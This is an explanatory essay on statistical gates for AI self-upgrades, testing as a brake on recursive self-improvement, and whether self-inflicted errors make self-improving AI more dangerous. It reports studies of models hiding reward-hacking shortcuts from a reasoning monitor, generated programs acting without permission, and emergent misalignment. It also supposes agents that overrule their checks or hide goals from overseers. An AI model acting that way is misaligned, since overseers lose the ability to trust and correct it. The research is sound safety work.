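A trial gives only a sample of an upgrade's behaviour, so a gate needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a test that works like a series of bets on the new version. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the test counts only the tasks that exactly one of them solves. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time the new version solves such a task, and shrinks by half each time the old version does. The gate accepts the upgrade if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new version.

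If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets are at best fair, so the average stake can't rise above 1. At most one useless upgrade in 20 can then reach a stake of 20, however often the gate checks the results. ZayxShawn used small models that revised their own prompts to compare the betting test with a simpler rule, which kept any change that scored higher. When each run included one real improvement among many doubtful changes, 30 to 42 per cent of the changes the simpler rule accepted were not improvements, while the betting test accepted only the real one.

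But the 5 per cent limit applies to each upgrade separately. If an agent proposed 100 useless upgrades, the test might accept about five. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead limit the chance of accepting even one useless upgrade over the agent's whole life. They start with a total error budget δ, such as 5 per cent, and give test number *k* the share

α<sub>*k*</sub> = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

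The shares are half the budget, then a sixth, then a twelfth, and so on. They never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. In a betting test, the stake has to reach 1/α<sub>*k*</sub>, so the evidence required rises quickly with each test.

| Test | Allowed chance of error | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 |

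With a budget of 5 per cent, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every accepted upgrade really improves the agent's average score on the type of task the test uses. The guarantee holds only if the agent finalises each upgrade before the gate draws the evidence and can't change the gate. Failed tests also use up their share of the budget. The agent may still accept no upgrades, and the guarantee doesn't cover abilities that the tasks don't measure.

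Wu and colleagues tried the method on a network that sorts images into 100 categories. The first proposed change raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points over 25,000 comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second had gained 0.4 points during development but nothing in the fresh comparisons, so the gate rejected it. In a final check on other images, the rejected version was only 0.04 points more accurate, so the agent lost very little by rejecting it.

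In simulations, tests under the strict budget rejected more real improvements. Wu and colleagues considered a modest improvement that would win 55 of every 100 comparisons. With up to 512 comparisons, a test that allowed a 5 per cent chance of error would accept it 28.7 per cent of the time. At the stricter error level that the budget allowed for the tenth test, the same method would accept it only 4.6 per cent of the time, and even the best possible test would accept it less than 15 per cent of the time.

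One simulation ran 40 rounds of proposed upgrades with small gains. When every test allowed a 5 per cent chance of error, the agent accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 3.95 per cent of runs. Sharing an error budget across the tests cut this to 0.15 per cent, but it also cut the average number of good upgrades accepted per run from 1.3 to 0.3. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that made no difference, so the agent gave up real improvements for very little extra protection.

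The loss grows over time. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence per test is limited, under certain conditions an agent with this kind of budget will almost certainly eventually stop accepting upgrades, even if good ones keep arriving.

### Limiting the share of bad upgrades

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a looser requirement. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted upgrades that are unacceptably bad. One bad upgrade is a smaller share of ten than of two, so the gate can become more lenient as the agent accepts more upgrades.

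In the experiments, the total error budget was 30 per cent over 30 rounds. If the gate divides it evenly, the allowed chance of error is 1 per cent for the first test and rises by one percentage point with each accepted upgrade. After four acceptances it is 5 per cent, and the stake needed has fallen from 100 to 20. A language model can instead direct more of the budget to promising upgrades. The guarantee holds even if the model chooses badly, because the total stays the same.

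The guarantee is weak. With these settings, an upgrade counted as unacceptable only if it lowered the agent's average score by at least 10 percentage points, and up to 30 per cent of accepted upgrades could be that bad. A series of smaller losses wouldn't violate the guarantee. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of medical software by Jean Feng and colleagues, who called this gradual decline "bio-creep". TRUST also reuses test examples between rounds, which can inflate the scores of bad upgrades. The guarantee assumes a limit on this inflation, but Gao and colleagues have no way to measure that limit from data.

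In practice, TRUST did much better than its guarantee. Gao and colleagues compared several gates on agents that revised their reasoning rules, memory and working procedure. They used two language models and three sets of tasks, two with questions about texts and one with programming. The figures in the table are averages over the six combinations of model and task set. SGM is the method of Wu and colleagues.

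| Gate | Accepted changes that were no improvement | Improving changes accepted | Final gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep anything that scores higher | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 points |
| SGM, Hoeffding version | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| SGM, Bernstein version | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 points |

TRUST rejected about six out of seven real improvements, yet its agents finished slightly ahead of agents that kept any change with a higher score. The agents without TRUST improved faster at first, then lost some of their gains. Their largest drop from an earlier level averaged 5 points, compared with less than 0.1 points for agents using TRUST.

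However, Gao and colleagues had planted weaknesses in the original agents, so a few large corrections were available and easy to detect. If an agent already works well and has only small improvements left to find, rejecting six out of seven would probably hurt it much more.

The two versions of SGM accepted almost nothing because each test used at most 40 examples. Under Wu and colleagues' Hoeffding formula, an upgrade would have to score about 32 points higher than the old version to pass in the first round and 52 points higher in the last, and few upgrades improve that much. Betting tests, which Wu and colleagues also describe, usually need less evidence, so the comparison is better evidence about these two formulas and the small samples than about the idea of a lifelong budget.

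### From the sandbox to real use

A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can act without affecting anything outside it. Even without statistical error, a trial there measures performance only on the sandbox's tasks. In work by Shang and colleagues, skills that had been checked raised the agent's score by 26 points on the tasks it had learned from, but by only 12 on tasks it had never seen.

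A trial's result also depends on the type of task. The unchecked collection of 179 skills, which had lost most of its benefit on the original tasks, still raised the score on a set of short, single-command tasks from 57.5 to 65.5 per cent. Shang and colleagues suggest that short tasks use few skills, so faulty ones have fewer chances to do harm. In a trial that used only short tasks, the collection would have looked like a clear improvement on the original agent.

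A trial may miss rare faults. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on any day. A 30-day trial has a 3 per cent chance of revealing it. An agent, unlike a person, can run 100 copies for 30 days, which raises the chance to 95 per cent if the copies meet different situations. But extra copies don't help with a fault that takes 60 days to develop, unless the sandbox can also speed up time.

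Real use also involves conditions that are hard to reproduce in a trial. Lonkar notes that an upgrade can pass a benchmark and then fail under a heavy workload or interact badly with other tools. If the hospital agent's successor practises on last year's records, the trial can't show how doctors will respond to its orders. The successor may also behave differently in a trial, since models can often tell tests from real use.

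Lonkar therefore recommends a further stage between the sandbox and full use, called a canary deployment, in which the new version does a small part of the real work while people watch for problems. The hospital agent's successor might first suggest orders without placing them, then manage the stock for one ward. If it orders too little, that ward can borrow from the others. The trial still has to last long enough to include a surge in demand. If surges come only in winter, an upgrade ready in April may have to wait until the following year.

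## Does the risk of self-inflicted error slow recursive self-improvement?

If the hospital agent's upgrade has to wait for a winter trial, so does every later upgrade that builds on it. The risk to competence could therefore slow recursive self-improvement. Each version needs testing before it helps make the next, failed upgrades waste the work that went into them, and the changes left after the easy ones may be harder and riskier.

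### The argument for a brake

Yampolskiy expects ordinary self-improving software to run into diminishing returns once it has found the easy gains. In one of his examples, a program that speeds up other programs is applied to its own code. It might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second, then find nothing left to improve after a few more rounds. In theory, a system that could repeatedly replace its whole method would escape this limit. Yampolskiy considers it an open problem whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

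Nothing goes wrong in the example, but shrinking gains make any risk harder to justify. If each round carried the 2 per cent chance of ruin used in earlier examples, this program would probably have reason to stop after the second round.

Yampolskiy also discusses an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that if each AI can build a slightly more capable one, the series will eventually reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next AI. The brake argument is a reason to doubt this assumption, because designing an AI includes finding out whether the design works, and an agent that is twice as intelligent can't necessarily do that in half the time. The hospital agent's successor might think of a better forecasting method in seconds, but it would still have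 to wait until winter to test it.

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff online in 2008. Hanson argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations by different people, so a single system was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own ability to improve could do so. Their disagreement affects how much the risk of botched upgrades would slow self-improvement, though that risk wasn't their main subject. If progress takes many small changes, an agent has to check all of them and how they work together. If one insight can lead to a long series of improvements, as Yudkowsky expected, a few careful tests may be enough to get the process started.

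### How much testing can limit the pace

The following model is an illustration. Suppose one cycle of self-improvement takes 100 days, 80 to design and build the upgrade and 20 to test it. If better AI makes the building *s* times faster but can't speed up the testing, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

100 / (80/*s* + 20).

When building is 10 times faster, the whole cycle is only 3.6 times faster. Even if building took no time, each cycle would still take 20 days, so the cycle could never be more than five times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it can run faster.

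The limit depends heavily on how long the testing takes:

| Days of testing | Speed-up if building is 10 times faster | Limit if building takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 |

If a test consists of many separate tasks, an agent could cut it from 20 days to 5 by using four times as many computers. More computers won't shorten the test for a fault that takes 60 days to develop. Automation helps if most of the time is spent on people reading results, though the evidence is mixed on whether agents' ability to check themselves keeps up with their other abilities. Testing may also get slower. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

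An agent could save time by starting on the next version before it has finished testing the last. If building takes 8 days and testing takes 20, it will have built two more versions by the time the first results arrive. But if the first version fails, the agent may have to throw away all three.

Failures slow progress too. If half of all upgrades fail and each failure uses up a full cycle, a success takes two cycles on average. If 90 per cent fail, it takes ten. A steady failure rate only slows the process by a fixed factor, but a rising one could bring it almost to a halt.

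Growth could still be very fast even if cycles can become no more than five times faster. Suppose every cycle succeeds and makes the agent 30 per cent more capable by some measure. In a year, its capability would multiply by about 2.6 with 100-day cycles and by more than 100 with 20-day cycles. The limit stops cycles from becoming ever shorter, but it wouldn't produce anything like the plateau Salib predicted unless the gains also shrank or failures became much more common.

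### Why the brake may not hold

An agent can try many upgrades at once on copies of itself. If each attempt has only a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 independent attempts have a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The agent can keep that one and delete the rest, so failures use up computing power instead of time. The Darwin Gödel Machine made progress through this kind of selection, even though many of its rewrites failed.

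This strategy requires a test that can identify the real success and enough computing power for all 22 attempts. Rewriting a scaffold 22 times is cheap, but training 22 versions of a laboratory's largest model would be very expensive. Laboratories can try ideas on small models first, but the results may be misleading. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a new design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Some changes do harm at small scale and help only at large scale, so a gate that relied on small trials would reject them.

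Davidson accepts that better algorithms may not show their full value without more computing power, which makes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone less likely. He thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves little time for growth in computing power to inflate the figures.

A competitor may also skip the tests. In the 100-day cycle, skipping the 20 days of testing leaves it with 80 days of work, so it moves 1.25 times as fast as a careful developer. Once AI has made building 10 times faster, the competitor needs 8 days and the careful developer 28, so the competitor moves 3.5 times as fast. The temptation to skip tests therefore grows as AI speeds up everything else. The competitor may eventually lose more time to its faults than it saved, but perhaps not before it has taken the lead.

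### The pace of AI research in 2026

The best public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and, more tentatively, that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

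The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where checking is easiest.

Testing and failed upgrades evidently didn't stop progress from speeding up. But a doubling is well below the fivefold limit in the illustration, so it can't show whether such a limit exists. Better evidence would be the share of each cycle spent on testing, or the number of training runs a laboratory abandons. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. None of these directly measures how many upgrades fail.

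METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

Even so, the figures suggest that something is holding progress back. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers' work for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes as follows:

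1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they must be improving about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of this figure, or about four to nine times.
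3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the speed-up probably has to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which fits this estimate. So a tenfold increase in the speed of researchers' work may have only doubled overall progress. Part of the difference comes from the need to test ideas. Researchers run these experiments mostly to find what works, but the experiments often prevent damage too, because researchers leave an idea out of the next version if a trial shows that it makes a model worse.

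Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives computing power more of the credit. He uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (computing power for research)<sup>0.45</sup>.

If labour increases tenfold and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times faster. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI sped them up. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

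Unlike the 100-day model, Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up progress. A hundredfold increase in labour makes progress about 12.6 times faster, even with no more computing power. The formula assumes that more thought can always partly make up for fewer experiments, for example by helping researchers choose better ones. In the 100-day model, no amount of thought can replace the 20 days of testing. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a clever researcher can avoid many pointless tests but still has to run some.

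Anthropic's code output is some evidence against a strict bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Readers discussing an analysis by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa noted that if half of the engineers' time had gone to other work that couldn't speed up, faster coding could at most have doubled their output. An eightfold increase is possible only if the other work took up no more than an eighth of their time, or if it has sped up too. Part of the increase may also have come from engineers checking each piece of code less carefully.

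The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes a large part of the recent growth in AI's abilities to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If progress depended mainly on larger training runs, the supply of chips would limit its pace. Better algorithms loosen that limit, so the pace depends more on how quickly a laboratory can find out which of its ideas work.

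### A brake imposed by rule

If competence risk doesn't slow developers enough, a government could require them to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait longer.

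The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will start with a wait of only 14 days. The company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, by at least six weeks. It used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and not a response to an incident.

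Several critics think the waiting period would achieve too little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group studying how AI might develop. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days. Research would continue during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, the old one would do in 60 days what the new one would do in 40, so a 60-day wait would delay progress by only 20 days. Each new model would add another such delay to the total.

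In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's because both rely on the project's modelling. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and limits on the computing power that companies use for research. He also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since its other research continued.

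Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects more strongly to the 14-day version. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability, so the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop.

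Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Even a short delay puts a company that acts alone at a disadvantage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would remove this disadvantage among American companies but not against foreign ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

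Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits for their models' abilities and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, instead of after waiting a fixed time. One measure of ability would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while later training made its model much better at research.

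The effect of a fixed wait on competence risk depends on how long it lasts and what the company does during it. A fault that takes two months to develop would not appear during a 14-day wait but might during a 90-day one. Amodei's rule would also let the company use the new model for other work while it waited, which could reveal faults as a canary deployment would. But a flaw in how the model judges research ideas might not show until the model began work on its successor.

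## Do self-inflicted errors make a self-improving AI safer or more dangerous?

Competence risk can look like a safeguard. An AI that botches its own upgrades may stall before it becomes powerful, and its failures would warn people that something was wrong. An agent that knows it makes mistakes also has a reason to let others check its work, which would give people a continuing role.

The opposite view is that self-inflicted errors can make the agent more dangerous. An upgrade might leave the agent's power intact but harm its judgement, its restraint or its sense of how likely it is to be wrong, and nobody may notice. An agent whose behaviour shifts erratically can also be harder to guard against than one that steadily pursues a mistaken goal.

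Both kinds of accident are possible, so the answer depends on which abilities fail first and whether the failure is noticeable. Suppose the hospital agent places 100 orders a day, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and pharmacists catch 90 per cent of those. About three wrong orders get through each month. The other rows show what different upgrades might do.

| Effect of the upgrade | Orders a day | Wrong | Wrong orders caught | Bad orders that get through in 30 days |
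|---|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | 100 | 1% | 90% | 3 |
| Agent stops working | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Faster, equally careful | 300 | 1% | 90% | 9 |
| Faster, less careful | 300 | 2% | 90% | 18 |
| Faster, less careful, mistakes harder to spot | 300 | 2% | 50% | 90 |

The agent in the last row lets through 30 times as many bad orders as before. A manager might still prefer it, because it does three times the work and gets 98 per cent of it right.

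### Faults that stop the agent

Some self-inflicted errors make a system safer because its ability to improve fails early and obviously. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot that damages its gripper while practising loses all the later trials it would have learned from. The Self-Improving Coding Agent got stuck less than halfway through its run because its own rewrites overloaded its model.

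Selection weakens this safeguard. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards any new agent that can't run or edit code, and any sensible developer would do something similar. If 30 of 100 upgrades crash the agent and 10 damage it in less obvious ways, a test for crashes removes the 30 and keeps the 10, which still work well enough to do harm.

Faults also differ in whom they harm. A rewrite that makes an agent slow or wasteful mostly harms the agent and its owner, and because it also lowers the agent's results, an ordinary gate has a good chance of catching it. A rewrite that makes the agent open files without permission harms other people, and may raise the agent's score, because checking permission takes time. A gate will catch this only if someone has thought to test for it. The distinction isn't always clear, since a hospital agent that merely stops working harms patients unless staff can take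 over the ordering.

### Permission checks that went out of date

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two types of harm separately. The experiment started with correct programs that handled requests needing permission, such as writing to a folder, using a tool or acting on a user's consent. In each round, a language model wrote two new versions, following instructions such as making the program cheaper to run, and a selection rule chose which version would run next. The test environment kept its own record of every action, so a program couldn't hide an unauthorised one. A program also had to complete the permitted work, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything.

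In the main experiment, checking whether a permission was still valid used 12 units, while reading the version number on a local token used 1. A program could therefore use fewer units by storing the result and checking again only when the version number changed. Programs that did this passed every test. After four rounds, Zhang and colleagues changed the rules. In one variant, a permission could now depend on a higher one, and cancelling the higher one ended the lower one without changing the local version number. A program that relied on that number would keep acting after its permission had ended. The original program stayed correct because it checked the permission every time.

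Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced by then, 22 acted without permission under the new rules. Those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to leave permitted work undone, and those by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. GPT-5.6 Sol is probably the most capable of the three, but its programs had become more efficient by relying on an assumption that later stopped being true.

New tests exposed the fault at once, and further editing usually repaired it quickly. It persisted when the system chose among its saved programs by their old scores. Of 48 runs that used components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar open-source system, 22 kept using an unsafe program through 100 rounds of edits, although each archive contained a correct one. When Zhang and colleagues updated the scores with the current tests, all 48 runs selected correct programs. On unfamiliar combinations of events, 3 of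 the 48 were still unsafe after 60 rounds with updated scores, compared with 25 with the old scores.

Unsafe programs also survived without any change in the rules. If the current program and both new versions fail the tests, a system that only rejects the new versions leaves the faulty program running. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet each tried to repair the same 42 faulty programs. In 14 cases all three versions failed, so keeping the current program left it unsafe. Going back to the original program instead made all 14 safe.

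Recovery also depended on which program the model edited. Three other models had six rounds to repair the 42 programs. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the faulty version, compared with one when they edited the original, though most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. A longer experiment on user consent gave a similar result. Whichever version the models edited, more than 60 of 72 runs acted without consent at some point. By the end, 90 per cent of the runs that edited the original were safe, compared with 33 per cent of those that edited the latest version.

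The systems recovered when they retested whatever was about to run and had a working program to fall back on. The fallback program also needs retesting, because 20 of 72 programs with a perfect record under the old rules acted without permission under the new ones. If nothing passes, the system can pause. Programs still improved usefully under these precautions. In the longer experiment, all programs under full testing, or under rollback to a version that passed current tests, finished correct and cost over 43 per cent less to run on average, excluding the cost of testing.

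The results are a serious problem for the idea that errors protect people by giving warning. Some systems carried on even though the failure was visible and a remedy was available. But the setting also favoured recovery, because the original program was correct, someone wrote tests that exposed the fault, and the models doing the editing never changed. An agent that has altered its own judgement may have none of these advantages.

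### A training error that improved the visible measure

Zhang's team could rely on a record that the programs could not influence. Developers often rely instead on a model's written reasoning, which a fault can distort. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

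Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms that openly referred to shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer. But features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reward couldn't depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less.

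Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the total grew by the same 26 per cent, it would take 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, but a monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement.

People made this mistake when they trained the model, but an agent that chose its own training could easily make it too, and its logs would look better afterwards. A hidden fault normally gets past a gate only by luck. In this case, a gate that preferred fewer mentions of shortcuts would have favoured the faulty version. The model could still do its tasks, but its reasoning had become a worse guide to how it did them.

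### Narrow retraining and broad misconduct

Retraining can also change how a model behaves in areas far from the training examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after further training only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it with incorrect advice and with harmless-looking examples. An agent that retrains itself for one narrow job might therefore change how it behaves everywhere.

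Whether this is a loss of competence is partly a question of measurement, since a model that has become worse at answering may look malicious when it is only confused. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to separate the two. They trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, then tested them on topics outside the training. For each of eight types of misconduct, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), they calculated

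Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

where *r* and *r*′ are the rates of misconduct before and after training. If a model deceives in 60 per cent of cases before and 80 per cent after, Δ is 0.5, because its conduct has moved halfway to the worst possible rate. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. Those models hardly changed, so the bad answers were responsible and not the training as such.

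The average Δ ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another. Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original ability on tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions. One of the six, Llama-3.3-70B, still had a Δ of 0.306, so a model's conduct can fail well before these abilities do. The model that changed most also lost 6.7 points of ability, so some of its apparent misconduct may have been incompetence.

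But all eight models gave coherent answers less often after training, which the ability tests missed. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points, although its ability score rose by 1 point. Rambling or nonsensical answers are a loss of competence by any ordinary standard. Made-up facts are harder to classify, because a model may have lost the knowledge or stopped using it. Domingues and colleagues think lost ability doesn't explain their results, but they can't rule it out entirely.

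One way to test whether a model has lost an ability is to see whether the ability can return without further training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity as it ran, using a pattern associated with honesty in the original model. At least 20 per cent of answers remained misaligned, but the honesty score rose to as much as 79.4, higher than before the training, so the model evidently could still be honest.

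*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of internal patterns throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to none and raised the average coherence score from 85.9 to 96.3. This suggests that some of the incoherence came with the misalignment rather than from separate damage. On present evidence, emergent misalignment is mostly a change in what a model does with its abilities, with some loss of competence. It is closer to goal drift than to the Mars rover's damaged computer, although "goal" may imply more consistency than the behaviour shows.

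Weak evidence also suggests that misconduct and poor calibration are correlated. The online article *why do models task game* finds that models that cheat more on agentic tasks are also more likely to make up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. The two might have a common cause, such as the developer's priorities, so this doesn't establish that worsening one would worsen the other.

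Such changes can be easy to miss. Many studies measure emergent misalignment with the same eight open-ended questions. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code and models trained on one set of incorrect mathematics both scored zero for misalignment on these questions, although the first group had become more discriminatory and the second more deceptive. When two retrained models had identical scores on the questions, their largest difference on any one type of misconduct was typically 0.28, about four times what chance would produce. A gate that used only those questions would have missed these differences.

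A better check on upgrades might focus on the questions a modified model is most likely to answer badly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow training helps predict which questions those will be. It is less certain that the damage can be repaired easily. Some studies had found that a little further training quickly restores good conduct, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, controlled for differences in the length of the training answers.

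### Erratic agents and misguided ones

People can roughly predict what a competent agent with a mistaken goal will do. They can expect the paperclip AI to seek steel, and guard the steel. But if an agent's judgement fails in different ways over time, they may not know what to guard. The hospital agent might order too little insulin in March and ten times too much in April.

On the other hand, an erratic agent should find it harder to carry out a long, complicated plan. If a fault makes it bungle 1 per cent of steps, and one bungled step ruins the plan, it has only a 0.7 per cent chance of completing a 500-step plan. This is perhaps the best argument that incompetence protects people from the worst outcomes, such as an AI secretly preparing to take control.

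The argument is much weaker if the agent can notice and correct its mistakes as it goes, as good coding agents already do. It also doesn't apply to harm that takes only a few steps. The same agent has a 95 per cent chance of completing a five-step plan, which may be enough to delete a database or send a dangerous order. A fault may also affect some abilities more than others. Anand's edited model became worse at judging evidence while its exam score stayed the same, so an agent might still carry out plans well but lose its ability to tell which plans are sensible. Self-modification could make this worse over time, since an imperfect optimiser's small lapses can grow into large ones.

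### Whether an error-prone agent would ask for help

An agent that accepts it might be wrong has good reason to consult an independent judge, like the one in the earlier calculation. But it has reason to consult people only if they are the best judges available. An older copy of the agent might be cheaper and faster, although people may be better at noticing that the test itself is wrong.

Even an agent that wants people's help might want it only to improve its competence, not to correct its goals. An AI with goals that people would reject still benefits if they find the bugs in its forecasts, and it has a reason to hide those goals while they look.

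A bad upgrade can also remove the agent's wish for outside checks. Suppose an earlier upgrade has left the agent overconfident, so that it thinks the next one is 99 per cent likely to be good when the true figure is 70 per cent. Approval from the same judge would raise its confidence only to 99.8 per cent, so it would see little point in asking. If the judge rejected the upgrade, the agent would still be about 93 per cent confident, which is above the 80 per cent it needed to go ahead in the earlier example, so it would overrule the judge.

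*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) raises a similar concern about robots that learn in the physical world. An upgrade can change a robot's estimates of what is hazardous, and if the robot also revises how it decides which upgrades to accept, mistakes about safety can carry over to later versions. The paper therefore proposes keeping the evaluator and its standards out of reach of the improvement procedure, so that the checks continue even if the robot no longer sees a need for them.
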